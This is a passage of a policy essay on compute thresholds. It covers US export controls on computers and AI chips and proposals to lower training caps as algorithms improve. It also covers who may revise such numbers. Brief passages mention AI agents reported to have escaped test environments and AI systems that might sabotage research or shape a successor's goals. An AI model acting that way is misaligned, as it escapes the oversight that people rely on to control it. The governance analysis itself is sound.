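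Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Many military applications needed fast computers, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that restricting computers at a controllable level of performance would severely hold back. Requiring all three is a more demanding test than asking whether some use lies above L, and probably a better one, because a use that no adversary is pursuing gives little reason to restrict sales.

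### A waiting period written into law

In 1997, Congress added a second threshold in the defence authorisation act for the 1998 fiscal year. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the secretary of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The government also had to check on these computers after delivery.

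The act let the president raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report on foreign availability, the military uses the new level would allow, and the effect of those uses on national security. The increase took effect six months after the report. The administration could still change the ordinary licensing thresholds by regulation, so those could rise sooner. In 1999, the licensing threshold rose immediately from 2,000 to 6,500, while exporters had to wait about 180 days for the notification level to follow, according to the Federal Register's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999).

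Even the starting level of 2,000 MTOPS was late, because Congress put it into law in 1997, the year by which the 1995 study had predicted that faster computers would be widely available. The Commerce Department confirmed the prediction in a May 1998 press release, which is reproduced in Young's *HPC Report* (1998). McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

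By about the time each six-month wait ended, the next increase was under way. The level of 6,500 was proposed in July 1999 and took effect around the start of February 2000. On 1 February the administration proposed 12,500, which took effect on 14 August. The White House had announced another round of increases on 3 August. If a limit has to double every year to keep pace with the market, as this one roughly did, it will be 29 per cent too low on the day it takes effect after a six-month wait, compared with 11 per cent after a 60-day wait.

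Computer exporters supported a shorter wait, but serious concerns about the idea were raised at a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2000. Congress cut the wait to 60 days that October. President Clinton sent his report on the 85,000 level to Congress on 19 January 2001, his last full day in office, and the new notification level took effect on 20 March. He had also recommended that the incoming Bush administration try to have the requirements repealed, but in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep them.

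### What GAO asked and what the government answered

The wait gave Congress time to check the president's reasons, and it assigned that work to its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). In September 1998 GAO's *Export Controls* found that the executive branch had not worked out how particular countries might use fast computers for military purposes other than nuclear weapons, or what speeds they would need. In later reviews, GAO found that the government had based increases on the availability of computers and had never clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each level. No law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

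In March 2001, Westin told the Senate on GAO's behalf that the latest increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, was inadequately justified (*Export Controls*, 2001). After the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO again called for more thorough analysis (*Export Controls*, 2002).

The Clinton administration answered that the controls did not work because buyers could get the machines elsewhere. The Register (2001) reported that officials in the new Bush administration did not accept this. Ten months later the administration more than doubled the limit and, according to IT World Canada, gave much the same reason as the Clinton administration had. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had promised to review the levels every six months and was looking for a better measure than MTOPS, according to its *High Performance Computers* (2001).

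In the Stanford framework's terms, the government was arguing about L while GAO was asking about U. If L has passed the threshold, the government's answer is enough, because the control no longer works, whatever the computers are used for. But that answer depends on the evidence about L, some of which was weak. GAO had found in 1998 that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to comply with US controls. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls. Two of the three Japanese competitors said they had sold nothing to Tier 3 countries.

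The increase to 190,000 MTOPS, in particular, looks as if it was chosen to fit a product about to go on sale. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that Intel's new Itanium chip prompted the increase, and a popular server with 32 of those chips was rated at exactly 190,000 MTOPS. The new limit was also more than fifteen times the speed of a fast desktop in 2004, and far above the 20,000 MTOPS that the 1995 study gave for acoustic sensor design.

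The stronger argument for raising the limit was that buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster instead of buying a single fast machine. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this. But clusters did not suit every task. In one test that Goodman and colleagues describe, a cluster of up to 16 IBM workstations ran a weather model four times slower than a single-processor Cray rated at 500 MTOPS, and adding machines beyond about eight brought little improvement. L therefore differed from task to task, but both sides argued over a single number.

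### Changing what the number measures

By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had all called for an end to MTOPS. GAO objected that the formula reflected a processor's clock rate but not how fast a computer could fetch data or pass it between processors. The think tank argued that no single measure could rate a system of networked machines and that the controls should be dropped altogether. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect common standard was better than none.

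On 24 April 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, Federal Register, 2006). Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is the rate at which a computer can add and multiply floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, weighted by processor type and measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second). The threshold then began rising again, from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 by the early 2020s.

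Moving the threshold changes only how many machines are above it, while changing the formula can also change how the machines rank. MTOPS counted operations on shorter numbers and operations other than floating-point arithmetic, which APP leaves out, so a machine built for those tasks could score well on MTOPS and badly on APP. APP fit the concerns of officials in 2006, who worried about simulations that needed long, precise numbers. It is a poor measure for AI because developers train most models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP does not count.

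Changing the formula for a threshold can also be harder than raising the threshold. The 1998 act let the president raise the notification threshold but defined that threshold in MTOPS, so McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the switch to APP might need congressional approval.

### The limits on AI chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to control advanced chips using a measure designed for AI. The measure that later replaced it, *total processing performance* (TPP), is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. NVIDIA's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The 2022 rule covered chips that had the equivalent of a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

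The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid them by making a chip that missed either one. NVIDIA made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the processing speed of the A100 but links of only 400 gigabytes a second. Slower links make it harder to train one model across thousands of chips, but the A800 was still usable for that, and link speed matters less for smaller jobs.

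The government could have lowered the limit on links to 400, and NVIDIA could have answered with a chip at 390. Instead, in October 2023, it dropped the link condition and added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out the new limits:

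| Group | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper group | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper group | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower group | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower group | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The A800 was now above the line without any change to the 4,800 figure. The density test addresses a different workaround, in which a buyer combines many small chips to match one large one. For example, three chips of 1,700 TPP each total 5,100. If each measures 280 square millimetres, its density is 6.1 and it falls in the upper group. If the designer spreads the same performance over 800 square millimetres, density drops to 2.1 and the chip escapes, but the buyer pays for almost three times as much silicon. Avoiding the new test is therefore expensive, whereas a designer could avoid the old condition by giving up something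 that customers could partly do without.

The new thresholds did not stop firms from designing chips to fall just below them. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under the TPP threshold of 2,400 in one test and the density threshold of 3.2 in another. Officials had expected something like this. Chips in the lower group could go to some buyers after prior notification. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes this arrangement as a "gray zone", with the possibility of further restrictions later.

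Since then the government has loosened the rules for some chips without changing the threshold. In January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began deciding licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Federal Register (2026) notice requires, among other conditions, that an independent laboratory test every shipment and that the total sent to China and Macau not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers. This cap is a relative threshold because it rises with US sales.

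### Renting instead of buying

All these rules covered sales of hardware, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a new rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in any of about twenty other restricted places, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the capacity of linked sites that share work, to stop operators from dividing it.

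Twelve million TPP is about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed on 16-bit numbers, these chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in a year. Training runs usually achieve 20 to 60 per cent of full speed, which would give 5 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 operations, close to the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. A company could therefore rent just under the limit and still train a large model over a year.

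This limit has no scheduled increases and will become outdated, as the MTOPS limits did. If the best chips keep getting about 1.4 times faster each year, in two years about 380 of them will together reach 12 million TPP, and smaller customers will start to need licences.

In December 2026 the rules cover both chips, which the control list still identifies, and rented capacity. Before November, exporters needed licences to send the listed chips to about 40 countries, or anywhere to companies headquartered in China and other restricted places, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds the limit on rented capacity and extends the country controls to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It also rescinds the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's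 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Machines already abroad

Raising the threshold for computers did not automatically reduce supervision of machines sold earlier, though they should have needed less. Exporters no longer had to file post-shipment reports on computers up to 85,000 MTOPS sold under the main licence exception, but the Bureau of Industry and Security limited this relief to exports made on or after 20 March 2001. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that about 700 inspections were overdue, including some of computers no longer advanced enough to control. Inspectors were spending time on obsolete machines while Chinese authorities denied them access to advanced ones. GAO had pointed out that even a completed inspection established only where a computer was, not what its owner used it for.

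Governments sometimes recovered or moved a machine after an illegal sale. A Sun Microsystems computer that reached a Chinese military research institute in 1997 went back to the US that November. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules, and after two years of talks it agreed only to move them to a civilian computing centre nearby. These were single, identifiable shipments, and it would have been much harder to recover every machine bought lawfully before a rule changed.

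Tightening an export limit does not bring back machines that have already been exported. The October 2023 rule required a licence for further sales of the A800 to China, but Chinese companies kept the chips they already had, so anyone who expected the change could buy before it took effect.

The November 2026 rule reaches some existing chips because it controls their use. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs authorisation to start renting out restricted amounts of computing on chips it has already installed. Operators that were already serving restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that miss the deadline risk losing access to future exports. That threat is strong for an operator that plans to keep buying American chips but much weaker for one that already has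 all it needs.

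## Lowering the line: caps meant to hold a danger in place

The US kept raising its limits on computer exports because fast machines had become too common to control. A cap meant to keep anyone from building a dangerous AI model has to fall over time instead, because algorithmic progress would otherwise let someone build that model without exceeding the cap.

Suppose two legislatures both set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, one to watch the leading developers and the other to prevent a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, the first legislature can raise its threshold to about 10^28 in three years and still cover them. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for the capability threefold a year, the second has to lower its threshold to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period. The two thresholds would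 then differ by a factor of about 2,600, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

### Proposals for a falling ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in Time magazine in March 2023 for a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to lower the cap over the following years to offset more efficient algorithms. He did not say where it should start or how fast it should fall.

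*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for choosing each new level. A panel of experts would meet regularly to revise the ceiling, which might start at 10^25 FLOP. The panel would follow models' results on a broad set of capability tests and lower the ceiling when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. For example, if a score that used to take 10^25 FLOP now took 4 × 10^24, the ceiling might fall by the same proportion. The paper argues against using capability tests to trigger a pause directly, because they miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but describes them as useful for tracking how fast methods improve.

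Such a panel can only react, because by the time a model shows that less compute is enough, its developer already knows how to train it. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and the margin would have to cover this delay as well. They also propose building mechanisms into hardware to shut down large clusters that exceed the limit, though they accept that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use.

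MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted a full agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the US and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing until superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, can be built safely. They expect that to take decades, perhaps. The main limits are these:

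| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs advance notice, approved methods and written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Running a model made before the agreement | Allowed |
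| Group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |

These levels are low enough that training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took almost ten times the banned amount of computation, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that amount by mid-2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such proposals and finds that their thresholds are generally lower than those in existing laws. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because a low initial cap leaves room for algorithms to improve before a dangerous model can be trained below it. They also count each low-precision operation as a full operation, so developers cannot reduce the total by training with 8-bit arithmetic.

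The draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP because of existing models. Many of them have open weights, so the coalition could not stop people from running them, but it could stop large modifications. For V4-Pro, 10^23 FLOP is about 1 per cent of pre-training, so an ordinary fine-tune would fall just within the limit. The limit applies to each run, and the draft's definitions leave open whether compute from several runs on the same model is counted together.

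Existing chips get no such exemption. Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips above the limit into declared facilities, because Scher and colleagues think the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, regardless of how many new ones factories produce. This is stricter than US export controls, which have mostly left machines already abroad in place.

Letting people run existing models is safe only if those models cannot do much AI research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to. But Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in late 2026 that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors by summer 2027. If he is even roughly right, an agreement signed after then could not safely exempt the latest models from monitoring.

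The draft has no schedule for lowering its limits. The head of its technical body could change them at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the US and China, each with a veto, so a deadlock would restore the old, higher limit while algorithms kept improving. A yearly reduction written into the agreement would avoid this, because a country that wanted a slower decline would have to persuade the other to agree.

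### How long a cap has room to fall

The two bounds that Goodman and colleagues used for computer exports also apply to a cap on training. The upper bound, U(t), is the compute needed to train a dangerous model at time t. The lower bound, L(t), is the most compute anyone can gather on hardware that no government monitors. A useful cap has to be below U(t) to prohibit the dangerous model and above L(t) to be enforceable.

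For computers the upper bound rose over time, but for a dangerous AI model it falls. If a is again the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, and h is the yearly growth in what unmonitored hardware can supply, then

U(t) = U0 / a^t and L(t) = L0 × h^t

and the two bounds meet after

t = log(U0 / L0) / log(a × h)

For illustration, suppose a dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP today and unmonitored hardware can supply 10^23. Nobody knows the true value of either. The table uses a = 3 and h = 1.3.

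| Years from now | Dangerous model needs | Unmonitored hardware supplies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 100 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.4 |

The bounds meet after about 3.4 years. If a is 10 they meet after 1.8 years, and if a is 60, the top of the published range, after 1.1 years.

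In this example, a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP would fail after 2.1 years at a = 3, when the dangerous model first fits below it. Lowering the cap as fast as necessary would add only 1.3 years, until the bounds meet. At a = 60, it would add only six months.

The draft agreement states its hardware limit in H100-equivalents, so faster chips would not increase what a legal, unmonitored group could do. But even 16 H100s can do a lot of training if they run for long enough. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, or roughly 5 × 10^23 in a year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP today and that requirement falls threefold each year (a = 3). After 2.7 years, those 16 chips could train the model within a year. Ten such groups training one model together could start a year-long run after less than eight months. The draft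 forbids linking groups in this way, but enforcement would depend on inspectors detecting it.

### When compute limits stop working

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, a co-author of the draft agreement, examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce such a cap. A cap on training works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters. If algorithms keep improving, inspectors will have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. He thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

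The cap could fail well before then if developers learn to train one model across many distant sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, and that inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. As one remedy, they discuss limiting how fast data can travel between groups of chips. Training needs much more of this traffic than running a finished text model does, so a slow connection would hamper training but leave ordinary use mostly unaffected.

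A cap may not be repairable once someone has trained a model it was meant to prevent. Barnett points out that a developer can't prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy of a model. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves copies on many chips. Lowering the cap would do nothing about the existing model, so governments would have to control the clusters that can run it, which are far smaller than those needed to train it.

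Barnett also expects no clear warning before that point, because researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it and nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early. This argument is fairly persuasive for the measures he recommends now, which include tracking chips, steering small buyers towards cloud services and keeping chip production concentrated. He expects these to cost relatively little, and many milder rules would also require governments to monitor chips. The lack of warning is a weaker argument for imposing a strict cap immediately, because the same uncertainty means the cap could come years before it was needed, at much greater cost.

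### Capping research as well as training

Slowing algorithmic progress would extend the life of a cap more than lowering the cap would. In the illustration, cutting the rate of algorithmic progress, *a*, from 3 to 1.5 would increase the time before the bounds meet from 3.4 years to 6.9. If unmonitored hardware also stopped improving, the bounds would take more than 11 years to meet.

The draft agreement therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips and ways to make them. Its technical body would classify each kind of work as controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

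Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. An advance of that size would immediately shrink the ratio in the table from 100 to 14. To check that researchers comply, they would use interviews, employment records and auditors placed in some organisations. They think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

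But tracking researchers does little good if AI systems do the research, as Barnett acknowledges. Several proposals from 2026 would limit the computation available for automated research.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) sets out four options for slowing AI development in the US. Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, call the ideas tentative, having spent less than a week on them. The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computation to serve outside customers.

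A more lasting option caps research compute indirectly, by reserving most of a company's computation for other uses. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work, leaving at most 5 per cent for private research and training. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety work, so competitors would benefit from any other advance it tried to pass off as safety work. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether the work was really about safety.

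For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, 5 per cent of its computation comes to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year, six times California's threshold. If the company's total computation tripled, the regulator would have to cut the share from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent to keep the amount of private computation level, and cut it further to offset better algorithms. Lifland and colleagues would have the government adjust the percentages as it measures how capable models have become. Adjusting them controls the pace of progress but, unlike a fixed ceiling on each run, does not by itself rule out any particular model.

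Another option is to let companies do the research only with models that finished training some minimum time ago, perhaps nine months, so that a new model could not immediately help build the next one. This limit rises automatically as models reach the required age. It slows the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor, and it delays the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

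Lifland and colleagues would ideally cap risk itself, for example at 1 per cent existential risk per month, with independent assessors judging each company. That risk would be very hard to measure, and the limit is looser than it sounds, because a company just below it all year would accumulate a risk of about 11 per cent.

IFP, a Washington think tank, would apply limits only once automated research reaches certain thresholds. Policy would then give companies incentives to move computing power and staff from automated research to other work, such as running existing models and developing new applications. This avoids slowing companies before there is a reason to, but it depends on choosing the thresholds well and noticing in time when a company crosses one.

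California may be the first government to try a cap of this kind. In November 2026 a report from its Government Operations Agency recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) describes the power more broadly, as letting the government limit the use of AI to design AI.

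Wiblin gives the most specific account, in which companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Like the AI Futures percentages, a fixed cap on the share would allow more research computation as companies grew, so the state would have to keep lowering the cap to hold that computation constant.

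The law would also need a definition of AI research that companies could not get around by relabelling their work. This will be difficult because, for example, an AI agent that makes a company's software run faster might help its customers and its next training run equally.

For now the cap is only a recommendation. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the report, but Wiblin notes that Becerra left the cap out when he listed the measures he liked. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028, so by Wiblin's timeline the cap could come too late.

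### Objections to a falling cap

A falling cap eventually reaches ordinary computing. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three years. Enforcement would also get harder as the limit fell. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a site with 100,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They agree that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong even if it worked, and they want to restrict research so that the limit need not fall that far. Few private individuals would notice the rule at first, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

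But restricting research also makes enforcement more intrusive, because the state would have to monitor what scientists study and publish as well as inspect training code and data. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that an unrestricted race would be worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This argument will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

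They also point to precedents. The US keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, which is a good parallel for inspecting data centres. The parallel for research is weaker, because although US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The government dropped a test case that arose in 1979.

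Countries that refuse to join could gain from everyone else's restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The coalition they propose would deny chips to outsiders and impose sanctions, and could then disrupt any project that continued anyway. Barnett accepts that this might, in an extreme case, mean military force. He also warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and refuse to let inspectors into military sites.

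Lifland and colleagues reply that a US slowdown would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible, but it would not slow the progress Chinese companies make on their own, so the American lead would probably still shrink during a long slowdown.

A cap on compute may also encourage the algorithmic progress that undermines it, since a company that cannot use more compute has more reason to look for better methods. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Companies already have strong reasons to economise, and Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, though no law required it to. A cap that covers only training does not address this problem. The draft agreement also bans research into better methods and allows only approved methods in any run above 10^22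 FLOP, which makes a secret improvement hard to use on a large scale.

A researcher could still discover such an improvement in smaller experiments, which need no approval. The larger model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft agreement.

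## Who may move the number, and on what evidence

A cap that has to fall and an export limit that has to rise both need somebody who can change the number. Laws and bills on AI let legislatures, agencies or the European Commission change it, and a few rules tie the number to the market so that it can move without a new decision. If the old number stays in force until someone acts, every delay helps developers whose models have fallen below it.

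### Advice to a legislature

California's act leaves the decision with the legislature. The state's Department of Technology issues yearly reports recommending changes to the act's definitions, starting in 2027 according to the Carnegie Endowment. It may recommend a higher or a lower number. The statute requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to hear from academics, industry and open-source developers. It must also aim for definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Those two aims favour compute over tests of ability, since developers cannot test a model's abilities before training it.

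An earlier draft of the act, Senate Bill 53, would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The yearly report replaced that power, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amended bill. A California Assembly committee explains that the bill's supporters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

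Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* leaves open whether the department can persuade the legislature. It predicts that the law will need repeated updates because algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. That rate corresponds to an *a* of about 1.7 and is slower than any estimate in Epoch AI's range. Even at that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 6 × 10^25 a year from now.

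The department will also have little evidence to work with. The act doesn't require developers to state in their published reports how much compute a model took. The attorney general also reports to the legislature but must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The quarterly reports on computing power that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 would give the state more reliable evidence than outside estimates.

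Governor Newsom ordered the agency's recommendations on 18 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, and set a deadline of 16 November (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A law based on them would usually not take effect until January 2028, but Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect on the day the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

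Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so an urgency measure is possible. But it would need nearly all of their votes, so each reluctant member would have a chance to weaken it. A bill that changed only the number might do better than one that also created new powers, because legislators would have less to disagree about.

### An agency that sets the number

Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of a new board. The agency would have had to consider how much compute went into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and outside advice. If it missed its first deadline, the thresholds in the statute would have remained in force until it acted, according to AGORA's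 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

The agency could have raised or lowered the compute threshold, but the bill limited the effect of lowering it. A new model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that sum, which rose only with inflation. At realistic prices, $100 million buys between 1.1 and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so lowering the threshold below that point would have covered no additional models. The bill's sponsors probably meant the sum to reassure small developers.

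In his veto message, quoted in a July 2025 California Assembly analysis, Newsom argued that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Yet the bill he vetoed had a procedure for updating its threshold without a new law, which the act he signed a year later lacks.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure filed with the California Attorney General, would let a commission adjust the 10^26 compute threshold by regulation. It also lists other signs of a large developer, such as a valuation above $10 billion or more than 500 employees working on AI, so an outdated compute threshold would matter less.

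Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more restrained version in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, Congress has been able to bind an agency in this way only by passing a measure through both houses and either getting the president's signature or overriding a veto. The secretary would therefore do little more than draft the next statute. This would give Congress a technically informed starting point and make it hard for an official to change the definition without warning, but any change would still have to wait for legislation, which is the slowest part of the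 process.

### The European Commission's two powers

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold by *delegated act*, a regulation that the Commission adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. The new number takes effect unless Parliament objects by a majority of all its members or the Council objects by a qualified majority.

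A European definition becomes law if Parliament and the Council do nothing, whereas under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill a definition would lapse without action by Congress. Parliament and the Council still keep a good deal of control, because either can revoke the delegation at any time.

The test for moving the number is loose. The Commission must move it when necessary for the threshold to reflect "the state of the art", and the article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make a change necessary. Algorithmic improvements favour a lower threshold, while more efficient hardware favours a higher one. On the same evidence, the Commission could justify 10^26 if it wanted to follow the largest training runs, or 10^24 if it wanted to follow a dangerous capability. It left the threshold at 10^25 in guidelines it published in July 2025.

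The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, a power that American bills mostly lack. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the act lists what the Commission has to consider, including the model's size and training data, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask it to reconsider after six months.

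Designation lets the Commission reach a dangerous model that a compute threshold alone would miss. It would be useful for a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose training compute is so close to 10^25 that nobody outside the company can be sure which side it is on. The evidence is also easier to get than in California, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask their developers for technical documentation that includes the compute used. But the Commission must designate models one at a time, and each decision needs staff and reasons that will stand up in court. If methods improve threefold a year, the Commission would soon be designating so many models that changing the threshold would be better.

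### Numbers that move with the market

The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the US government issued in January 2025 and has since rescinded, controlled the export of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model. The reasoning was that stopping a foreign buyer from getting a closed model is pointless if the buyer can download a better one.

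The rule directly incorporates L(t), the lower bound from the Stanford studies of computer exports. The government did not have to forecast what was uncontrollable or hold hearings on it. When somebody published a stronger model, the control would loosen automatically. It could only loosen, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

The arrangement gave control of the number to whoever published the best open model. A Chinese company could have lifted an American export control by releasing its model's weights. That is reasonable for an export control, which is meant to deny buyers something they can't easily get elsewhere. It would make much less sense for a duty to test. If an open model can help someone break into a power company's network, a second model with the same ability still adds to the danger, particularly if it is cheaper or easier to use. Its developer therefore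 has no less reason to test it.

"Less powerful" is also harder to apply than a number. V4-Pro took about a tenth of 10^26 FLOP to train, so it would have exempted nothing if officials had compared models by compute. If they had compared abilities, it might have exempted closed models that took more than 10^26 FLOP. Two companies could therefore read the same rule and disagree about whether they needed a licence.

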